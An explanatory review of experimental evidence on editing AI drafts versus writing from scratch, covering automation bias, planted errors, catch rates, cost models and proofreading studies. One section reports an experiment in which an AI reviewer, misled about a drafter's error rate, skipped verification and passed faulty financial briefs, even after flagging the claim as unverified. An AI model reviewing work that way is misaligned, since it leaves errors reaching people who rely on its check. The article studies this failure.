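# Writing from Scratch versus Editing a Faulty AI Draft: The Experimental Evidence

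## What the experiments compare

Many people now write by correcting an AI draft instead of starting from scratch. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a letter, a medical report or a legal memo in seconds, but some of what they produce is wrong. Experiments have tested what happens to those mistakes when a person edits the draft, and whether the finished document is better or worse than one the person writes without help.

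Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin writes through a hospital's website to ask whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The doctor can write a reply from scratch or edit one that an AI system has drafted. The draft is polite and clear, but it says "Ibuprofen is safe to take with your medication," which is false because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The doctor may notice the error and send a sound answer, but otherwise the patient gets dangerous advice under the doctor's name that the doctor might never have written from scratch.

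Hospitals already offer this choice. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe a system at Stanford that showed clinicians the patient's message and an AI draft, and let them start from the draft or from a blank reply. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied a similar arrangement in a Dutch academic hospital, where the software did not let clinicians send a draft without review.

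### Why the rules rely on a human reader

Under *California AB 3030* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical information must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exemption for published text. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to label it, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, review means that a person with relevant knowledge examines the substance; a spelling check doesn't count. (The doctor's reply falls outside this rule anyway, because the guidelines of the European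 Commission (2026) do not treat private professional correspondence as published.)

American lawyers work under a looser standard. In its first ethics opinion on generative AI, summarised in LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), the American Bar Association tells them never to rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task. A commentary in the National Law Review objects to that flexibility because lawyers who come to trust a tool may check it less and end up filing fake citations.

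Human review of AI drafts protects patients and clients only to the extent that reviewers find the mistakes, and there is a long-standing reason to doubt that they will. Rule-makers like human review because a doctor or lawyer is trained to judge the text and can lose their licence. A regulator who cannot inspect every AI draft can at least hold that person responsible.

The reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The idea predates language models and comes largely from aviation studies. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define the bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the machine.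 The doctor in the example may have "warfarin" in plain view on the patient's medication list and still let the ibuprofen sentence through. A lawyer may leave a citation unchecked because the memo around it reads well. The EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias.

### Naming the errors

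Experimenters who study how editors handle mistakes need to know where the mistakes are, and the surest way is to put them in the draft on purpose. These are called planted or seeded errors. An experimenter might change a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams in a discharge letter, or move the filing deadline in a legal memo by a month. The method also suits ordinary office writing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes tasks, such as writing a persuasive essay, in which an AI tool first produced a plan and then a draft. In one task, the planted error was a step missing from the plan.

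A natural error is a mistake the AI system made by itself, so somebody has to audit the text to find it. Some are easy to spot, such as the drafts that rendered "hearing loss" as "no ears", which the team found while preparing the Dutch hospital's system. Others are matters of judgement. In an example from Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, the AI draft advised a patient to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample, because norovirus can linger that long, and the doctor's reply advised four weeks. The AI may have been mistaken, or the doctor may only have wanted a margin. An auditor would have to decide whether the draft was wrong, whereas experimenters who plant an error know in advance that it is one.

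A hallucination is an error in which the AI system invents content. The standard legal example is a citation to a nonexistent court case, and a medical example is a visit note that lists a symptom the patient never mentioned. Medical authors sometimes prefer "confabulation", as in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care.

Errors can also be classed as commissions, where the text states something false, or omissions, where it leaves out something necessary. The ibuprofen sentence is an error of commission. A visit note that doesn't mention a penicillin allergy contains an error of omission, and so does a legal brief without the leading precedent against the client. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that omissions may be harder to catch because the reader has to recognise what is missing. The two kinds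 can be equally harmful, so some researchers record severity as well as type. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians sorted the faults of AI-written visit notes into accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, then rated from 0 to 5 how much harm each could do if nobody corrected it.

Older research on automation uses "omission" and "commission" in a different sense, which causes much confusion. In that research, an omission error is a person's failure to notice a problem that the machine did not flag, and a commission error is a person's acceptance of wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) follows this usage. A medical student in the experiment who overlooked a dangerous drug and prescribed it made an omission error. Judged by the prescription alone, the same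 mistake would be a commission error, because the prescription orders something harmful. For edited documents, it is more useful to classify errors by the text, because an auditor can do so without knowing what the editor saw or thought.

After the doctor edits the draft, the reply can contain two kinds of error. If the ibuprofen sentence is still there, it is a retained error. If the doctor replaces it with a recommendation to take up to eight grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum, that is an introduced error, because it was not in the draft. Lawyers can also introduce an error when they replace a fictitious case with a real one and get the year wrong.

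The catch rate is the share of planted errors that a reader identifies or corrects. A false alarm is a correct passage that the reader marks or changes as if it were wrong. For example, a lawyer who has heard about invented cases may strike out a real one because it has an odd name. False alarms waste time and can also introduce errors, such as when a reader changes a correct dose to a wrong one.

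### Choosing what to compare

None of these counts can show whether the draft was worth having. To test that, an experiment also needs people to write without an AI draft, either a separate group or the same participants on other tasks. Researchers can answer different questions by comparing other conditions, in which people start with a correct AI draft, a faulty AI draft, a draft by a human writer, or a standard template of the kind many professions already use.

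| Starting points | Question |
|---|---|
| Faulty AI draft and no draft | Does correcting a wrong draft end in a worse document than writing alone? |
| Correct AI draft and no draft | What does a draft contribute when nothing is wrong with it? |
| Faulty AI draft and correct AI draft | How much damage do the errors do, among people who all have a draft? |
| AI draft and human-written draft | Do people edit a machine's text differently from a person's? |
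| Faulty human-written draft and no draft | Does any wrong draft cause trouble, whoever wrote it? |
| AI draft and standard template | Does the AI draft improve on the boilerplate already in use? |
| Standard template and no draft | What does ready-made text do to a document before AI enters the picture? |

Readers most often misinterpret the comparison of faulty and correct AI drafts. If people with faulty drafts finish with worse documents, the errors did harm, but this doesn't show that they should have written unaided. The writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* required every participant to use the AI tool, so the experiment can compare ways of presenting AI help but has no unaided group to compare them with.

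Lyell and colleagues come closer to a full design, though they tested alerts instead of drafts. They had 120 medical students prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. For each student, the system sometimes gave correct warnings, sometimes missed the one dangerous drug and warned against a safe one, and sometimes gave no warnings. Even without warnings, students started from a list of medicines that already included the dangerous drug. The experiment therefore compares checking with and without a machine's help. To match writing from scratch, students would have had to choose the medicines without a list.

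Templates raise a similar difficulty. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three radiology readers wrote reports on chest scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half the drafts. The template describes a healthy chest, with lines such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). For a patient with such fluid, that line is false until the radiologist changes it. Radiologists working without AI were therefore also correcting a text, though its errors were in predictable places. This makes the template a fair stand-in for current radiology practice, but a poor substitute for writing from a blank page.

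Including human-written drafts lets an experiment separate the effect of AI from the effect of editing anybody's prose. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers revised scientific abstracts, some AI-generated and some human-written. In a study of errors, both kinds of draft would need to contain the same mistakes. Otherwise, a difference in the final text might come from the quality of the drafts rather than from how people treat a machine's writing.

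A comparison can also mislead if writers choose their own starting point. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians saw the patient's message and the AI draft before choosing how to begin. A clinician may have chosen the blank reply because the draft was bad or the question was hard, and had already had the chance to read the draft, including any wrong statements. The blank replies therefore can't be treated as the work of an unassisted group. Assigning writers at random and hiding the draft from those who write alone removes both problems.

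### Why a catch rate is not enough

Whether editing an AI draft works better than writing from scratch depends on the net error difference, which is the number of errors in the final edited document minus the number in the document written without help. A catch rate supplies only part of the first number. Suppose doctors edit a set of AI replies to patients with ten planted errors and catch seven, leaving three. Doctors who write unaided also forget allergies, misremember doses and misread the question. The edited replies are better if the unaided replies to the same patients contain four errors of similar weight, but worse if they contain only one.

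Lyell and colleagues needed the condition without warnings as a baseline, because a student who overlooks a dangerous drug when the system fails to flag it might have overlooked it anyway. Only errors in excess of those students make without warnings can be attributed to the faulty help.

A high catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence could catch every error in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many various AI reviewers found, but did not measure false positives. Signal-detection measures address this weakness by accounting for false alarms, but a study that uses them still needs an unassisted group for comparison.

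### Detection, final errors and graded quality

Studies of AI drafts report at least three outcomes under headings like "accuracy" or "performance", and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

Detection is the number of errors people find when asked to look for them. Asking changes the task, because a proofreader in an experiment knows or soon guesses that the text contains mistakes, while a doctor with twenty messages waiting has no particular reason to suspect the draft she is reading. People who find an error may also fail to repair it. For example, a reader can underline an incorrect sentence about ibuprofen and replace it with something equally wrong.

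Errors left in the final document are the ones that reach the patient or the court. Acosta and colleagues measured these by having an independent, experienced radiologist check every signed report for clinically significant errors. This kind of audit counts both errors retained from the AI draft and errors the writer introduced, and it works equally well on documents written without AI, as a fair comparison requires. However, the auditor may also miss errors, and the count excludes any judged less than clinically significant.

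Graded quality is a rater's overall judgement. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. They scored overall quality on a five-point scale and how much editing each reply seemed to need on a four-point scale. The researchers note that this did not establish clinical safety.

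One problem with grades is that they can combine accuracy with other qualities. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* lists relevance, readability, empathy and tone alongside accuracy among the qualities that raters assess. If a rater gives the ibuprofen reply one point out of five for accuracy and five for each of the other qualities, that dangerous reply would average 4.2. A curt but correct reply, with five for accuracy and three for everything else, would average only 3.4.

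Some studies also report how much of the draft people changed. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared the wording of the draft with that of the sent message, and *Accepted with Minor Revisions* measured edits in characters. Such figures are easy to collect but are a poor measure of errors. A doctor can make the ibuprofen reply safe by inserting the word "not", or rewrite all the other sentences and still leave the patient at risk.

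## When editing a faulty draft leaves more errors than writing

A simple formula shows when editing a faulty draft does worse than writing without help. Let D be the average number of errors in an AI draft, s the share of them that the editor removes, and a the average number that the editor introduces. If people who write the same document unaided leave w errors on average, editing produces the worse document when

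D(1 − s) + a > w.

The left side minus w is the net error difference. Planted errors let experimenters measure D and s, but not a or w.

In an invented example, AI drafts of a hospital discharge letter contain four errors on average, doctors who write the letter themselves leave 1.5, and doctors who edit a draft introduce 0.3 new ones. Editing then leaves fewer errors than writing only if the editors miss fewer than 1.2 of the draft's four errors, which means catching more than 70% of them. Editors who catch 60% leave 1.9 errors per letter, 0.4 more than doctors who write it themselves.

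In general, editing and writing leave the same number of errors when the catch rate is 1 − (w − a)/D. The table uses the same invented values of w and a and shows the net error difference for better and worse drafts. A positive number means editing leaves more errors than writing.

| Errors in the draft | Catch 30% | Catch 50% | Catch 70% | Catch 90% | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
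| 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.1 | none needed |
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 40% |
| 4 | +1.6 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 70% |
| 8 | +4.4 | +2.8 | +1.2 | −0.4 | 85% |

Editing a draft with one error leaves fewer errors than writing unaided, even if the editor catches nothing, but with eight errors this is true only if the editor is a very good proofreader. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), thirteen beginners at describing videos for blind viewers linked the usefulness of AI drafts to their quality.

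Whether editing leaves more errors also depends on who is editing. A careful doctor who leaves only 0.5 errors when writing alone would have to catch 95% of the errors in a four-error draft to do as well by editing. The same draft can therefore reduce errors in a weak writer's letters but add errors to a strong writer's, unless the strong writer is also much better at catching mistakes. An editor who introduces more errors than they would have made by writing will leave more errors even if they catch every one in the draft.

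The table holds the catch rate fixed while the draft improves, but real editors may catch a smaller share of errors as drafts get better. Someone who has just read twenty clean letters may skim the next one.

### What an extra error may cost

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, builds a model in which the worker decides how long to check. Lijo starts with two measurements. Time saved is the reduction in working time when people use the tool, as a share of unaided working time. Excess escaped defects are the percentage of assisted documents that go out with a defect, minus the percentage of unaided documents that do. This differs slightly from the net error difference, because a document with four errors counts the same as a document with one.

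Whether a tool that saves time but lets through more defects is worth using depends on the harm a defect does. Lijo leaves that figure open and calculates the break-even defect cost, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra defects per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes for every three extra defects. The tool is worth using if each of those defects takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with later. A misspelt name in an internal memo falls far below that threshold, while a patient's stomach bleed far exceeds it, though minutes may not be a sensible unit for that harm.

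The idea comes from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it produces. For a tool that is slower but lets through fewer defects, the rule reverses, and the tool is worth using only if avoiding a defect is worth more than the break-even figure. Lijo also applies the measure to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly, and gets about 48 minutes.

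### How long it pays to check

In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, a worker who checks for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ at five minutes, the worker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each further five minutes turns up 63% of whatever is left, so the returns shrink quickly. The formula comes from a 1946 US Navy report on how to search for targets.

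An error that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair, and an error that goes out costs c minutes later. It makes sense to keep checking as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute on average. The best checking time is therefore

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

Below the threshold q†, errors are so rare that checking wastes time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is 0.85%. The table gives the formulas' results for drafts of different quality, first for a worker who knows the AI's error rate and then for a worker who believes it is a tenth of its true value.

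| Drafts with an error | Checking time, correct belief | Sent out with an error | Checking time, belief ten times too low | Sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 4.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | none | 2% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The third column is surprising. When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the well-informed worker spends over eleven minutes less checking each document, but the finished document has exactly as many errors as before because the share of errors the worker catches falls from 96% to 58%. A better AI model therefore saves time without reducing the errors in the finished document, until the model is so good that the worker stops checking altogether.

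Whether this worker does better than someone writing alone depends on the threshold. If unaided writers send out 3% of documents with an error, 0.85% is a clear improvement. But if the worker loses only 110 minutes when an error gets through, the threshold rises to 5%, and a worker who correctly weighs search time against that loss will let through more errors than unaided writers do, even without automation bias. The remedy in the model is to increase the loss from an error or to make errors quicker to find, for instance by putting the source next to each figure, since halving the search time halves the threshold.

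With drafts that are wrong 20% of the time, an over-trusting worker who believes the rate is 2% finishes about 12 minutes sooner but sends out ten times as many errors. A manager who measures only speed would prefer this worker, but once the harm from those errors is counted, the average loss is 33.5 minutes per document. A worker who is too suspicious, believing the error rate is ten times higher than it is, loses only about seven minutes.

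A worker who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below the threshold. In the example above, Lijo calculates that 95% confidence would require auditing 352 consecutive error-free drafts of the same kind.

### Where the model breaks down

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, so the model doesn't apply to the four-error discharge letter. It also assumes that repaired drafts are sound and that there are no false alarms, so it counts no errors introduced by the editor. These assumptions make editing look better than it otherwise would.

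The exact results depend heavily on the search formula. When Lijo tried differently shaped detection curves, the link between checking time and the AI's error rate changed, and the share of errors sent out was no longer constant. The effect of over-trust was more consistent. It made the work faster and less accurate in eleven of twelve comparisons, and never made it slower or more accurate. The direction of this effect is the same for any detection curve, because a worker who expects fewer errors has less reason to look for them.

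In the model, the worker also commits in advance to a checking time. If the worker stops at the first error found, 0.60% of documents go out with errors when 30% of drafts are wrong, compared with 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong. In this case, better drafts lead to slightly more errors in the final documents.

Old experiments on factory inspection give some reason to doubt that the search formula applies to people. In *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), sixty students inspected items at their own pace, and their decisions about when to stop closely matched a model of systematic search. Someone who checks a page line by line eventually reaches the end, but Lijo's formula assumes a searcher who never quite finishes. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives separate detection curves for systematic searchers. Neither study used prose, though, and someone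 who reads every line can still miss a false statement about a drug.

Lijo's model also assumes that the worker weighs costs perfectly. *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* tested ten people who accepted or rejected simulated computer chips under different defect rates and payoffs. In the model that best fitted their choices, people weighed gains and losses but adjusted too little when conditions changed. This is roughly what Lijo's model assumes, but a study of ten people inspecting simulated chips is weak support for it.

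### When the worker does not pay for the mistake

In Lijo's model, the worker counts all the later losses from an error, even those that fall on somebody else. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives the worker and the employer separate interests. For example, a hospital may lose much more from a wrong letter than the doctor who signed it does, but the doctor does most of the checking.

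Their model uses probabilities of success instead of error counts. The worker alone gets a task right with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. A worker who hands over the task detects a share φ of the AI's failures and redoes those tasks. The assisted result is right with probability p_a + (1 − p_a)φp_w. This is lower than p_w, so that using the AI makes the work worse, when

φ < (p_w − p_a) / [(1 − p_a)p_w].

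In their main illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker has to detect at least 38% of the AI's failures to be right as often as when working without it.

In this model, a better AI can make the final work worse, which goes further than Lijo's result. Suppose a worker cannot detect any AI errors, gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and gains 14 points from getting a task right instead of wrong (as in that illustration). Doing a task by hand takes 2 points of effort. If the AI is right 55% of the time, handing over a task loses the worker an expected 2.8 points through extra errors and saves only 2, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 65%, the expected loss falls to 1.4 points, and the worker hands over every task. This leaves the worker better off, but the employer is worse off because only 65% of the results are now right.

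Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases entirely right without AI and 15 with it, while the AI alone got 14. Using AI cut the time per case by about a third. These figures imply that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's failures and would have needed to detect 28% to be as accurate with AI as without it. However, a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the clinician was making diagnoses, not editing text. Huang and colleagues present the case as a demonstration of how to fit the model, and it is too weak to support more than that.

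### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI systems that check other AI systems' drafts. Each draft was a financial brief with nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from company filings published after the AI systems' training data were collected, so the reviewing system could not already know them. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or the wrong company.

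The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. By that count, a full check takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

When Lijo stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. At a 2% error rate, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every line in every review, and no errors escaped. The experiment didn't test the claim that a better AI makes work faster without leaving fewer errors, because the reviewer could check everything in nine steps, leaving no errors to let through.

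To test over-trust, Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate in 40 briefs was 3% when it was actually 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it was told the true rate, and it made none in 29 of the 40. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the final briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Using the stated time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but let through errors valued at 135 minutes.

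The reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, so all the errors it missed came from not checking. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, errors still remained in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

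The experiment tested one AI model, so it provides no direct evidence about people. The model's instructions stated the costs, and it did the arithmetic it was given. A human reviewer gets tired, has other work waiting and seldom knows what a mistake will cost.

Lijo also compared reviewing a draft with writing from scratch. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, drafted twenty briefs for Sonnet to review, and Sonnet also wrote the briefs alone. Neither method left errors in the final briefs, so the comparison provides little evidence about which is more error-prone. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write alone and took 3.2 times as long.

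### Whether writing teaches the writer the facts

Both models leave out a possible advantage of writing from scratch. A doctor who writes a discharge letter has to look up the dose, decide which allergy matters and put the events in order, and may come to know the case better by doing so. An editor can skip most of this. If editors know less about the case, they will take longer to find an error. In Lijo's example, increasing the search time from five minutes to ten doubles the share of errors sent out, from 0.85% to 1.7%.

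*AI Scribes*, a commentary on software that writes medical notes from recorded consultations, argues that handing the note to an AI may change how a clinician thinks, because a clinician who writes a note is "forming and testing hypotheses in real time".

Some doctors report something similar. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used AI scribes. The doctors relied on memory to correct the AI's notes, yet five of them said they remembered patients less well when they had not written the note. One used to glance at a short note during the visit and think, "What bucket of questions did I forget to ask?" With an AI writing the note, that doctor might notice a missed question only after the patient had left. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated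 Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, a few clinicians reported that the AI's summaries did not remind them of the consultation the way their own notes did. These are impressions from a handful of people, mostly about follow-up visits, when the doctor has had weeks to forget.

Laboratory evidence for the idea starts with the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better if they produce it than if they read it. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate benefit. Many of these experiments used single words with missing letters, a much simpler task than writing a legal memo. The effect also shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when one group produces the material and another reads it, according to *Investigating a mental effort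 explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*. That is a problem for the rival account, because many experiments on AI drafts compare separate groups.

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, reports a school experiment that comes closer to real texts. In it, 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages and took a test three days later. They understood and remembered more after taking notes, with or without a language model, than after using the model alone, though most preferred the model and thought it more helpful. The experiment supports the view that writing helps people remember facts, but an editor usually has the patient's chart or the case file open and doesn't need to remember it for three days.

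Better memory may not help people find errors. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes earlier research in which people became familiar with a passage and then proofread it. Those who had typed it out were more likely to notice misspellings, but those who had written their own essay from its contents were not. This result is weak evidence about false statements, because readers often need to know the facts to detect them.

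There is also a theoretical objection, made in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, that most of the learning lies in judging a text, so a writer can hand over the drafting and lose little. A trial with about 100 law students is compatible with this. One group used AI to write a memo summarising the law, then answered questions and applied the law to a case without AI, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that these students did better on later work than those who had started without AI. The result is evidence against the general claim that people must write a first draft themselves to understand the material, but students who understand the law may still miss a wrong citation in a finished memo.

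## How many planted errors readers find

In the discharge-letter example, doctors had to catch 70% of a draft's errors to do as well by editing as by writing. Whether real readers can do that depends largely on the kind of error. When psychologists ask people to proofread a text with planted mistakes, readers catch about 90% of some misspellings but fewer than 40% of the words that change a passage's meaning. The lower rate matters more for AI drafts, because chatbots seldom misspell words but do make false statements. None of these experiments had a group that wrote without a draft, so they measure only how well people check a text.

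### Catch rates by type of error

Misspellings are easier to catch when they don't form a real word. In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) created misspellings by swapping two letters. In one experiment the swap produced a non-word, such as "trcak" for "track". In another, with different participants, it produced a real word that didn't fit, such as "trial" for "trail" in a sentence about marathon runners. Both experiments used the same original words, and a third of the sentences contained an error. Participants caught 89% of the non-words and 81% of the wrong words.

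Readers also reported errors in 2% to 4% of the correct sentences. To account for these false alarms, Schotter and colleagues calculated d′, a signal-detection score. They converted the catch rate and the false-alarm rate into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtracted the second from the first. The score was 3.05 for non-words and 2.53 for wrong words, so wrong words were harder to tell from correct text.

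These conditions were favourable because participants saw one sentence at a time and knew what sort of mistake to expect. They also adjusted their reading to the expected mistake. Those looking for wrong words spent extra time on words that were hard to predict from the sentence, while those looking for non-words did not. An editor who expects typos may therefore check an AI draft in a way that is poorly suited to finding most other mistakes.

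*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) used longer texts and included errors of meaning. Forty-eight volunteers, half aged 18 to 24 and half 64 to 79, corrected passages of about 350 words on paper, with seven minutes for each. Every passage contained eight misspellings, eight grammar mistakes and eight errors of meaning. In one passage, "never" replaced "ever" in a description of snow building up, and in another, "smokers" and "nonsmokers" were swapped. The volunteers found and corrected 76% of the misspellings, 63% of the grammar mistakes and 39% of the errors of meaning.

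Volunteers had more trouble finding the errors than correcting them. Shafto printed the errors in bold italics in half the passages. Volunteers corrected 83% of these marked errors and gave wrong corrections for 7%, but they overlooked 39% of the errors in the unmarked passages. Marking raised the share of successful corrections by 37 percentage points for errors of meaning, about twice the gain for grammar or spelling. Older volunteers did as well as younger ones on misspellings but worse on grammar and meaning. Volunteers with larger vocabularies did better at any age, but the hours they spent reading or writing each day made no clear difference.

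The 39% figure may be too high for false statements in AI drafts. Shafto's volunteers knew that the passages contained mistakes, which came about once every 15 words, and they could recognise many of the errors of meaning from the passage alone. A false statement in an AI draft can be harder to recognise this way, since a sentence like "Ibuprofen is safe to take with your medication" may contradict nothing else in the doctor's reply. The figure could also be too low, because a doctor knows far more about drugs than a volunteer knows about Himalayan snow.

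Readers catch some grammar errors much more often than others. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen studied this in 211 Danish high-school students, using naturally occurring errors. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub (2021) review experiments with planted errors, including several of their own. Adults in those experiments read one sentence at a time and then said whether anything was wrong with it. The table compares these results with those for spelling and meaning.

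| Planted error | Catch rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noun printed twice | about 90% | Huang and Staub |
| Misspelling that forms a non-word | 89% | Schotter and colleagues |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 86% | Huang and Staub |
| Misspelling that forms a real word | 81% | Schotter and colleagues |
| Misspelling in a long passage | 76% | Shafto |
| "The" left out | 67% | Huang and Staub |
| Grammar mistake in a long passage | 63% | Shafto |
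| "The" printed twice | 46% | Huang and Staub |
| Error of meaning in a long passage | 39% | Shafto |

The rates from Shafto count only errors that readers also corrected, which makes them slightly lower than pure detection rates.

### Why readers miss them

People read with expectations about what a writer is likely to mean, and they sometimes repair a sentence without noticing. Huang and Staub describe an experiment by Gibson and colleagues in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and then answered whether the daughter received something. Many answered as if the sentence had contained the missing "to". They were much less likely to ignore the extra "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". Gibson and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

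P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended).

Here P(intended) is the probability that a writer would mean a given sentence, and P(seen | intended) is the probability that a slip would turn that sentence into the words on the page. Writers omit a short word more often than they add one, so readers more readily assume that a "to" is missing than that one is extra. Huang and Staub caution that the question itself may have encouraged people to guess a sensible meaning.

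Readers also made fewer of these repairs when the experiment contained many other implausible sentences. If this carries over to AI drafts, readers will be more likely to misread a senseless sentence as sensible when the rest of the page makes sense.

Readers miss some repeated words because their eyes skip short, familiar ones, but skipping is only part of the cause. Staub and colleagues tracked readers' eyes over sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet." Even when readers looked directly at both copies of "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. When they missed it, their eyes moved just as they did over a correct sentence, without pausing or looking back.

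People also miss repeated words when they read slowly. Slower adults caught slightly more of them, but a small group of seven- and eight-year-olds, who read very slowly and seldom skipped a word, noticed only 18%, about the same rate at which they objected to correct sentences. In another experiment, people reading aloud left out one of the two copies of "the" more than 30% of the time.

Readers can also miss a false statement even when they read every word of it correctly. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah took the animals. The usual explanation for this "Moses illusion" is that readers check only whether a word roughly fits the topic, and Moses fits well enough because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament patriarch with a story about water. People noticed the error when the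 question named Nixon instead. Older adults in a later study that Shafto cites missed the Moses error but gave Noah's name when the experimenters asked them directly, so the illusion does not come from ignorance.

The Moses illusion is the most relevant of these findings to AI drafts, because a language model's false statements usually fit the topic. Ibuprofen is a plausible painkiller for a sore back, and an invented court case may come with a plausible court and year. A doctor who could explain in an exam why taking ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous might still miss the error in a sentence that recommends it, and smooth prose may make that more likely.

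### Proofreading your own text and someone else's

Writers often complain that they can't see their own mistakes. Two psychologists tested this in 1993. They gave students 30 minutes to write an essay on student life, and 20 minutes later each student proofread an essay containing errors such as "The best part of student like is socializing." Some students proofread their own essay, some proofread an unfamiliar essay by another student, and some proofread another student's essay after first reading a version without errors.

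The students caught fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But they caught the most in other students' essays that they had already read, so familiarity did not in itself make errors harder to catch. After a second experiment with a two-week wait before proofreading, the researchers concluded that writers miss errors in their own work because they know it extremely well, and that having written it has no further effect.

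Other experiments support the idea that moderate familiarity helps. *Proofreading familiar text* (1984) reports that people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they had read before. The kind of familiarity matters, though. In the research described earlier, typing out a passage helped people find misspellings, but writing an essay from its contents did not.

In a later experiment on collaborative writing, by contrast, people were better at finding errors in their own text than in somebody else's. A computer program had planted the errors in both texts by replacing short grammatical words with other real words. The researchers' explanation is that a mistake you didn't make stands out in a text you know well. The errors stood out less when other changes had made the text look unfamiliar. The two results may be compatible, since the type of error and the time between writing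 and proofreading could both matter, but the rule that people are worst at checking their own writing is too strong.

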